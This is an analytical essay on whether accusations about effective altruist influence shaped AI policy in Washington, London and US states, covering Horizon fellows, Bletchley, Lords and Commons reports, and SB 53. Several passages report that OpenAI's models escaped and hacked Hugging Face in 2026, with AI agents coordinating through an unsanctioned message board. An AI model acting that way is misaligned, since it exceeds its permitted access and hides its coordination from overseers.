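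Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired many effective altruists, replied in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He wrote that donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, and that these gifts should save more than 340,000 lives. These figures are a good answer to the line about shrimp and families, but they are irrelevant to whether the movement's money shaped AI policy.

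Some of Trump's supporters disliked the movement, and so did a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company. The donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and dismissed the movement's claims about AI safety.

### Two investigations of the network

The Washington Examiner, which had investigated Horizon in 2025, turned to Anthropic the next year. On 17 September, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies were backing organisations that warned of AI's possible harms. The suspected interest was now commercial as well as ideological. If a group's backers own shares in Anthropic, readers of its warnings should know that, whatever the backers think about effective altruism.

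The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, went further on 29 October. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. Wang closely examined *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies that called for a slower pace of automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given the letter organisational support.

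Page Hedley and Steven Adler lead Guidelight. There is good evidence of Hedley's long association with effective altruism. He has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX fund. The evidence about Adler is much weaker. He once worked for the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group backed mainly by Anthropic. Encode AI has support from Survival and Flourishing, a funder that also gave money to David Krueger, the Cambridge researcher who advised the British taskforce.

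These links show that some organisers had friends, employers and funders in common, but not that anyone planned the campaign before the OpenAI models escaped, which is what "premeditated" suggests. Wang also emphasises the timing of two bills. Two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of his own AI bill. Anthropic ranked among the top sources of campaign money for both. Companies cannot give directly to candidates for Congress, so such rankings combine gifts from employees and from company-sponsored committees.

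Both men probably had drafts ready, which is common in Congress and which some safety advocates openly recommend. In the LessWrong post *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) urged colleagues in November to have "something ambitious ready" in case a larger accident made Congress willing to act.

### Did the attacks stop the Senate bill?

The order of events makes it tempting to blame the attacks for the failure of the Senate's safety talks.

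| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September | Semafor reports that a bipartisan Senate safety bill is gaining momentum |
| 11 September | POLITICO reports an impasse over a Senate safety bill |
| 13 September | House Speaker Mike Johnson warns against burdensome AI rules |
| 14–15 September | Trump calls fears of AI a hoax; the Defense Department attacks effective altruism |
| 16 September | Semafor reports that the chance to act before the midterm elections has almost gone |
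| 29 September | Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar say the talks are at a standstill |

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that only a few senators were still trying to act before the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation. A Republican senator would have had good reason to avoid a public fight with him seven weeks before an election.

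But the talks had run into difficulty before Trump's posts. The entry for 11 September comes from ethanelasky's list of pending bills, which links to POLITICO's report of the impasse. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Johnson had also said, before the attacks began, that he did not intend to let the House act before a six-week recess that would last until after the election. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided on AI even within their own parties.

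Cruz had made the charge himself, yet two years after his letter to RAND he was negotiating a safety bill with Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He said that they did not yet have bipartisan agreement and that he was "frustrated" by the delay (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), though he may have had private reasons for saying so publicly.

Trump's opposition and the charge against effective altruists could also have had separate effects. He argued that America must not lose a race with China, and he expected AI and data centres to bring enormous economic growth. He would have had those reasons even if no effective altruist had ever funded an adviser. The charge would be partly to blame if a senator had dropped the bill because of who supported it, or demanded changes to keep those supporters out.

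Several Republicans continued to support AI regulation after Trump's posts. The next day, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal wrote to their leaders to press for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites. Blumenthal's office had hosted one of the fellows in POLITICO's 2023 report, which would have made him an easy target, but Hawley worked with him anyway. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a kill-switch bill, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, told Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*) that guardrails on the most advanced models "make sense to me".

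Three Republicans and seven Democrats in the House asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They wrote that companies' testing methods were "clearly risky" and that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Two of the ten, Obernolte and the North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee, had signed the December 2023 letter to NIST about the quality of AI safety research. Despite their doubts about the research, they did not oppose safety laws, and by 2026 they could cite an actual incident.

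Some of these Republicans had committed to supporting AI safety before the attacks, so their continued support is weaker evidence than support from new converts would be. They also did not get the votes they sought, and Stanciuc found no timetable for any of the three Senate bills then under discussion. Even so, the attacks did not make support for AI safety unacceptable among Republicans in Congress.

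Trump then shifted his own position somewhat. On 29 September, about two weeks after the "hoax" posts, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A voluntary accord is consistent with his opposition to regulation and may have eased pressure for a law, but it is harder to reconcile with his calling the danger a hoax or treating Anthropic as an ideological enemy.

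The election changed the bills' prospects again. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November, according to *Trump World Threatens Prosecution. Democrats Answer With Preservation Orders* (Bardella, 2026), and Blumenthal was due to chair the Senate's investigations subcommittee. From January, Democrats can decide which bills reach a vote, although Trump can still veto them.

### A funding test for AI evaluators

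Some of the bills under discussion would have the government license "independent verification organisations" to evaluate AI models. In November 2026 ethanelasky, who works in AI safety, reported hearing from people involved in writing the legislation about draft conditions for these licences. Under these conditions, an evaluator would have to be a for-profit company and could not hire anyone who had recently left a leading AI developer or take money from funders affiliated with one.

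According to the post, some of these conditions might exclude the evaluators Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, the successor to Christiano's testing project. The funding condition could affect any organisation with a grant from Coefficient Giving, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. This is ethanelasky's inference, and it depends on how the bill defines "affiliated".

The evidence is thin because it comes from one author, who heard the conditions in conversation, had no drafts to share and was barred by the event's rules from naming the speakers. The author also wants these evaluators to keep their role and was urging colleagues to lobby against the conditions. But the account is specific, and it concerns a decision that Congress has not yet made.

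If it is accurate, the charge of 2023 may have influenced a draft law, though there is a more ordinary explanation. Independence rules commonly bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they inspect. A drafter who had never heard of effective altruism could reasonably object to an evaluator that depends on an investor in Anthropic. A waiting period for former employees has a similar purpose, although it would reduce the number of available evaluators, since many of the people able to test these models have worked for the companies that build them.

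The for-profit condition is much harder to defend on those grounds. A company that depends on fees from AI developers has a strong reason to please them, and a nonprofit with other sources of money may have less. According to ethanelasky, someone pitched the conditions as a way to prefer evaluators backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, over METR. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, is a former president of Y Combinator, so a broad definition of "affiliated" might also cover the companies it backs. A definition that covered only Moskovitz would suggest that the drafters had a particular network in mind.

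The same post also supports the original reports' premise that Horizon gave people concerned about AI safety a route into Congress, and critics were right about that. It tells AI safety workers that congressional staff are "extremely important to convince" because they sometimes write bills themselves, and it recommends the Horizon fellowship as a way to join them. If a member of Congress introduces a rule against the network's funders, the hearings may show whether its supporters were worried about investors in AI companies or about effective altruists.

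## Did the charges change what ministers and Parliament did in London?

British politicians made much less of the charges than Trump's officials did. The clearest sign that the charges had any effect is a House of Lords report of February 2024, which cited POLITICO's coverage and called for the government to say more about its advisers' interests. The charges are harder to connect with anything ministers decided. Rishi Sunak's government had begun to focus on catastrophic risk before the main press reports about effective altruists appeared, and Labour's later changes to the policy did not address the critics' complaints.

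### How Sunak's policy changed

In March 2023 the government published a white paper promising a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". It set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields without a new law. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes how the emphasis then changed. The table adds The Citizens' investigation to the committee's dates, and its POLITICO headline comes from the committee's footnotes.

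| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | The white paper appears, and ministers announce a taskforce to build British capability in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT |
| 24 April | The taskforce gets £100 million, partly to "ensure sovereign capabilities" |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair |
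| 7 July | The government announces the end of the AI Council, an expert body that promoted the use of AI |
| 7 September | The taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce, to stress its work on risk |
| 9 September | The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, loses its advisory board |
| 14 September | POLITICO's headline says "Silicon Valley doomers" are shaping Sunak's AI plans |
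| October | The Citizens publishes its investigation |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the UK AI Safety Institute |

Sunak had committed to a safety summit three months before POLITICO's story. He did not cancel the summit or shelve the institute because of the story.

The change was also narrower than the headlines suggested. It affected ministers' attention, their choice of advisers and a budget of about £400 million up to the end of the decade, but not the law. The King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the government's bills for the coming year, contained no AI bill. Dame Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that the government's work remained balanced whatever the rhetoric. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, conceded that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk.

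### Why Sunak turned to safety

The dates are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, which is that the advisers named by The Citizens persuaded Sunak to worry about catastrophe. Hogarth took up his post 11 days after Sunak announced the summit, and the taskforce named its advisory board in September. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the summit, said on 8 November that he had arrived at the department ten weeks earlier. But advisers may have advised Sunak informally before their formal start dates, and Clifford was already helping to set up the taskforce before Sunak announced the summit.

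Advisers had more room to shape what came next. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee in September that Sunak had asked him to build a research team quickly and work out suitable guardrails. He said the taskforce itself had decided to start with national security.

The timing fits influence by company leaders better. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and the statement released afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Six days later hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who is another eminent AI researcher, and the three executives Sunak had just met. Because the researchers and the executives spoke within a week of each other,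 we can't tell from the timing which group mattered more to him.

Sunak also had something to gain from the summit. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"*, describe it as part of his effort to put Britain at the forefront of AI and to influence other countries' rules. Safety was a convenient subject. Britain could not match American spending on AI, but it could host a meeting and pay for a testing team, and neither required legislation, which his government had just declined to propose in its white paper.

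Clifford gave MPs a more technical reason for the summit's timing. He said that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and that he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

Most likely, the warnings of May 2023 made the subject urgent, Sunak saw a role for Britain in it, and the advisers then had a large say in the details. Downing Street's papers from April to June 2023 would be the best test of this, particularly any that record who first proposed a summit.

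### What Bletchley agreed

A draft of the summit's joint statement, dated 16 October, warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Milligan and Deutsch report that the most significant risks it identified were deliberate misuse and systems that might seek more influence and escape human control. The draft also praised AI's potential in health, education and clean energy.

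All 28 countries that attended signed the final declaration, including the United States and China. They also commissioned a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair, and agreed to hold two more summits. On the second day, nine companies told a smaller group of governments that they would allow tests for extreme risks before releasing their next models. The promise was voluntary, and Clifford said that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

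The declaration covered social harms as well as catastrophes, and researchers from the taskforce presented evidence that a model gave less ambitious advice when it had cues that the user was working class. Clifford cited this presentation on bias to rebut reports that the summit had excluded the subject. Officials may have added it because of the criticism, which would be a small effect of the charges, or they may have planned it from the start. Successive drafts of the programme would show which.

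### What MPs asked Clifford and Mian

Clifford gave these answers to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee six days after the summit ended (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technology, appeared with him. The Citizens' findings had come out the month before, but no member mentioned effective altruism or asked about Clifford's investments.

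The nearest anyone came was when Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Clifford why he was not going to work for the new institute. He answered, "I have patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders." Butler did not ask who the shareholders were, although The Citizens had reported that they included founders of DeepMind.

Clifford raised regulatory capture himself after Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative, asked whether safety rules might become so expensive that only big developers could comply. He agreed that this was "a huge risk" and said it was why the government wanted to test the underlying models and leave alone the small firms that build on them. He rejected the charge of capture, arguing that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny". That is a fair defence of the voluntary tests, which placed the burden on large companies, but it does not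 address whether those companies had too much say in what the tests would cover.

Members pressed much harder on priorities. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, asked whether bias counted as a safety risk, and Clifford said it did. Clark then contrasted Britain with the United States, where the Biden administration was giving federal agencies detailed instructions on uses of AI such as facial matching and tenant screening. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose their algorithms. By Clark's count, it had produced six reports in over a year, and the white paper had not mentioned it.

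Clark also asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes. Mian did not know, but maintained that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers. Tracey Crouch, another Conservative, reminded him that the committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill. He called the supposed conflict between present and long-term risks "massively oversold".

The MPs therefore shared the critics' worry that ministers were neglecting present harms, but treated this neglect as a fault in the government's programme. They could make that case by comparing Britain's rules with America's, without knowing who had funded anyone.

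One exchange did concern the choice of advisers. Mian said the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had closed because its members' terms had ended. Clark replied that it was normal to replace people. Camrose gave the Lords committee a different reason, a need for "greater agility". The two reasons could both be true, but neither explains why the government closed two bodies with broad remits while it was recruiting specialists in frontier AI and security. The timing of the closures is better evidence of narrower advice than most of what The Citizens found, and no donors were involved.

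### What the Lords made of capture

The Lords report discussed influence in more detail. It called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" and said capture could arise through lobbying, or because officials who lacked technical knowledge relied on a small group of private experts. It also warned of groupthink and reported concern that people focused on catastrophe, often those who had built the models, were dominating the debate.

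The charges about effective altruism had some part in this. The committee cited POLITICO's September story twice, once to support the statement that critics saw the focus on catastrophe as a distraction from copyright, bias and reliability, and once as a sign of public interest in Hogarth's views. Its American evidence, however, was a later POLITICO report that Google and Microsoft were funding congressional staff. The chapter's discussion of capture is about companies and never uses the words "effective altruism".

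Several of the committee's witnesses on regulatory capture had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, warned against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims of risk. The committee acknowledged that witnesses' interests had partly shaped their arguments about open and closed models, but it did not discount Andreessen Horowitz's warning for that reason.

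The peers found "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the change in policy. They still wanted more openness, including a public statement within six months of an appointment confirming that the person had dealt with any conflicts. They also asked ministers to add ethicists and social scientists to the institute's advisers, and to have outsiders systematically challenge its policies.

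If the charges had a lasting effect, it was most likely these recommendations. But the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, had questioned Hogarth about his investments on 12 September, two days before POLITICO's story, and the government had announced in June that he would sell some of them. Press attention probably strengthened her case.

Ministers conceded little. According to Computer Weekly, they replied in May 2024 that everyone joining the institute's research unit already had to declare conflicts of interest. Wired-Gov reported that Stowell wrote back the same day and continued to press them about capture and competition. The peers' pressure and the freedom of information request about Clifford may both have contributed to the publication of Hogarth's declaration that October.

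### How the peers judged catastrophe

The Lords committee assessed the danger itself mainly from evidence about AI. It used "catastrophic" for events that kill more than 1,000 people in Britain or cost tens of billions of pounds, and "existential" for threats to humanity as a whole. It judged catastrophic events unlikely but not impossible within three years. It was almost certain that existential risks would not materialise in that time, and thought it highly likely that they would not within a decade.

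Its expert witnesses were less sure. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". The models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, and he could not say that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. McLean said there were no agreed warning signs for the worst outcomes. This evidence supports the three-year forecast better than the ten-year one. The report's summary goes further and calls concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", while the chapter it summarises describes a continuing dispute among experts.

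Peers who worried about capture still wanted AI companies tested by law. The committee recommended mandatory tests for high-risk models and thought it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. Its report even cites a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in discussing how AI might help hackers.

Not every peer accepted the forecast. One speaker in the Lords debate on the committee's report was "deeply worried" about the speed of development and the lack of regulation (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*).

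### The Commons reports

By the time of Clifford's hearing, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already published *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), which endorsed the use of existing regulators. The committee published its second and final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May, shortly before the general election.

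In their final report, the MPs kept to the same approach but said the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators turned out to lack powers. UKAuthority reported that they saw the most far-reaching challenge as the "black box" problem, in which AI systems can make powerful predictions without anyone being able to explain how they reached them. The MPs wanted stronger tests of what the systems produce. Their case was based on how the technology works, so its merits don't depend on whether Open Philanthropy made any grants.

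The MPs also praised the AI Safety Institute's "impressive and growing" team. According to Research Professional News, their "major concern" was that the institute could not get access to developers' future models. If so, the promise nine companies made at Bletchley was not working as Clifford had described it. Critics of capture might have expected the MPs to complain instead that the institute was too close to the companies.

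### Labour keeps the institute

Labour kept the institute after winning the election in July 2024. In early 2025 the institute still hosted the staff who supported Bengio's international report, which Kyle, the technology secretary, called "a landmark moment" for cooperation on AI safety.

The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, still changed the emphasis. On 13 January 2025 he launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the government accepted all 50 of its recommendations for building data centres, opening up public data and spreading the use of AI. One would require regulators to report each year on how they had enabled innovation. Just Security's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, a critical commentary, quotes Starmer as saying that "the far bigger risk" was being left behind.

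The plan, written by Clifford, resembles the Lords committee's call to rebalance policy towards opportunity, but Labour had its own reasons to want growth. The Citizens' investigation implied that Clifford belonged to a circle devoted to alarm about catastrophe, but his plan fits the complaint about commercial influence much better. Just Security called its recommendations "decidedly skewed toward industry". The plan still addressed safety, proposing to strengthen the institute in a way that would not impede growth, as a speaker in the Lords recalled (Hansard, 2026).

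In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It was to concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved the institute away from present harms such as discrimination, which the critics of 2023 had wanted it to address, and the new name matched the priorities that Hogarth had defended to the Lords. Ministers may also have wanted to please Trump, who had revoked Biden's order less than four weeks earlier.

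Ministers still preferred to leave most regulation to existing bodies. According to Hansard, a minister told peers in January 2026 that the government took the institute's advice "very seriously" but believed the vast majority of AI should be regulated "at the point of use". That position is close to the one in the March 2023 white paper.

That month Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, argued for taking the risk of extinction seriously because Nobel and Turing prize winners who had built the technology were warning about it. His argument, recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), depended as much as the charges did on who was giving the warning, but he treated the source as a reason to believe it.

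### Burnham and human control

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 did more than the charges to reopen the question of legislation. Afterwards, Chi Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In her September letter for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, she noted that the AI agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. She also raised Clifford's job at Anthropic, but treated it as a separate problem and did not suggest that it made the danger less real.

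On 30 November Andy Burnham, now prime minister, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, headed "We need to draw a line in the sand", he warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. He planned to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair.

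The charges evidently had not made loss of control an embarrassing subject for a British prime minister. It is unclear whether Burnham reached his position independently of effective altruists. Records of whom he consulted, and the names of the officials and outside experts who advise his new committee, would help answer that. *Business Quarter* reported in December that he wanted international principles before a British AI bill, the order Sunak chose in 2023.

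## Did attention to catastrophe displace present harms or serve the large AI companies?

Critics in Washington and London said that the money behind the advisers distracted lawmakers from the harms AI already causes and served the largest AI companies. Experiments on the public have found little evidence of such a distraction, and the legislative record offers only uneven support for it. State laws on catastrophic risk exempt small companies from their main duties, which counts against the most common version of the claim that the money served large companies. But Open Philanthropy's main donor owned part of Anthropic when the first reports appeared, and by November 2026 some of the people most worried about catastrophe were complaining that effective altruists were too close to the company to restrain it.

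### How one fear could crowd out another

A legislature has a limited number of days for hearings and votes, and few staff who know much about AI. A committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't use that afternoon to discuss software that screens tenants. The displacement claim holds only if time is short and lawmakers would otherwise have spent the time they gave to catastrophe on present harms. It can hold even if everyone acted in good faith and the fear of catastrophe was reasonable.

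A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. That is a reason to discuss catastrophe, but it doesn't show that lawmakers can do so without neglecting something else. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that this neglect may affect some countries more than others. It points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that came before large language models, and questions why rich countries should treat extinction as the most important risk.

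The fullest recent statement of the critics' case comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the way longtermists calculate them. In those calculations, they argue, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now, and violations of rights do not fit easily. They write that work on long-term risks and work on present harms could in theory inform each other, but that people who calculate in this way cannot treat present harms as comparably important.

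Loi and colleagues also think longtermists underrate the danger that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They concede that it would take empirical research to show how common this blind spot is.

Their argument works well against a donor who acts strictly on the arithmetic. It is weaker against a senator, who answers to voters and can support both a privacy bill and a testing bill. Open Philanthropy does not act strictly on the arithmetic either, since it also funds work on global health and farm animals.

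Research money is a better example of displacement, because a funder can spend it only once. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. They argue that such spending leaves less room for work on immediate dangers, such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. But a funder with these priorities might otherwise have spent the money on malaria, which would not have funded studies of discrimination either. Displacement is more plausible among researchers, who may choose subjects that attract grants.

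### What three experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

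Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics. Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits on up to three scales: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

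In the third experiment, which used all three scales, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes. Reading about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not weaken their belief that AI could cause present harms. That belief rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by less in the third, where the increase could have been chance.

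One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). It deserves some weight because the measure is close to what critics had in mind, but there was no drop in the larger third experiment, which makes a real effect less likely.

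Survey participants could give every danger a nine, but a legislative committee that schedules one hearing has to leave out another. The first two experiments also asked people to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but the article bases its test of distraction on the ratings. Participants also spent only a few minutes reading five headlines, whereas a congressional fellow advises an office for a year.

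*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals. It leaves open whether talk of catastrophe changes what institutions fund, whom they consult and what they regulate. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

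The experiments are still indirectly relevant to politics. If warnings about extinction leave voters as worried as before about bias and lost jobs, elected politicians remain under pressure to address those problems.

### What lawmakers passed

If attention to catastrophe had displaced attention to present harms, bills on privacy, discrimination and fraud should have done worse after Congress became interested in catastrophe in 2023, and bills on catastrophe should have advanced instead.

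Congress was failing to pass privacy bills even without interest in catastrophe to distract it. A House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, but the full House never voted on it. A successor failed in 2024. Interest in catastrophe may still have made a privacy law harder to pass.

Loi and colleagues point to the AI forums that Schumer ran with Heinrich and two other senators, because Heinrich's office had hosted one of the fellows. The senators held nine forums in the autumn of 2023. One was about alignment and "doomsday scenarios", another was about national security, and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The number of forums on each topic doesn't show how much weight the senators gave it, but a group focused on catastrophe would have planned a different programme. The plan they published in May 2024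 called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development. If something pushed regulation of present harms aside in that group, it was more likely the senators' wish to promote AI than fear of the technology.

Congress did pass a law on one present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes this a crime, including when the images are made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Its Senate sponsors were Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, whose talks on a bill about catastrophic risk stalled the following year.

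There are more examples at the state level. In September 2024 the office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes and digital copies of performers. In the same announcement he vetoed SB 1047, the state's main bill on catastrophic risk. The legislature had passed the other bills despite months of argument over SB 1047. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, then postponed it after businesses objected to the cost.

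Britain is the critics' clearest example, because its renamed AI Security Institute kept weapons and cyberattacks among its priorities but not bias. In 2025, however, NIST put less emphasis on both catastrophe and discrimination, as one would expect if attention to both depended on whether a government wanted to regulate AI at all.

Some bills may have gone unwritten because nobody had time to write them, and counts of laws don't include those. Only a comparison of how committees and their staff divided their hours before and after 2023 would reveal that loss.

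### Could safety rules protect the largest companies?

Critics who allege regulatory capture start from the cost of complying with rules. Suppose that testing a model and documenting the results costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. A licensing requirement could do more damage, because an official could keep the start-up out of the market by refusing it a licence. An established company that feared competition might therefore welcome both testing rules and licensing.

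The suspicion that attention to catastrophe served the large AI companies had some basis. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal to create an agency that would license the most capable models, and Blumenthal proposed a licensing plan a few months later. Altman also told the senators that he did not want rules to hold back smaller companies, but a chief executive would say that whether or not he meant it.

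Large companies could also gain from weak rules. A law that requires them to publish safety plans they already publish adds little to their work, and it may satisfy legislators who would otherwise demand more. On this version of the argument, large companies would support modest duties and oppose strict ones, and small companies might be exempt, whereas on the first version, the largest companies would campaign for strict duties that also applied to small ones.

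Comparing what OpenAI and Anthropic asked for with what happened gives a partial test:

| Company and date | What it asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Federal licences for the most capable models | Congress created none |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | Rejection of SB 1047, in favour of federal rules | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| Anthropic, July and August 2024 | Changes to SB 1047; then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | The legislature made some of the changes before the veto |
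| Anthropic, July 2025 | Published safety plans from the largest developers, with a revenue threshold of, for example, $100 million | California required such plans, with a threshold of $500 million |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Credit in California for companies that had signed certain federal or European commitments | California allowed something similar only for incident reports |

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers with less revenue that train such models have lighter duties, including publishing basic information about each new model. Both groups must report serious safety incidents, normally within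 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that it also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million and set the threshold by a company's spending on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law before she signed it.

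A start-up with $10 million in revenue has no duties under the main provisions of either law, so neither law fits the charge that safety rules keep small rivals out. The $500 million revenue threshold is also the best evidence against David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei rejected the accusation. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and was one of the few companies to which its main duties would apply.

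The evidence better supports the claim that large companies settle for weak rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety plans before California required them. OpenAI went from asking for licences to opposing SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and let the state sue developers over serious harm. Anthropic fits this account less neatly, since it pressed for weaker enforcement in the bill and then gave the amended version qualified support. Illinois has since gone further than California with a law of July 2026 that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028.

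Even so, SB 53's modest scope does not prove regulatory capture. Legislators often start with disclosure when they know little about an industry, and Newsom had just vetoed a stronger bill. Comparing drafts of SB 53 with the companies' comments on them would show which duties legislators removed at a company's request.

### Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

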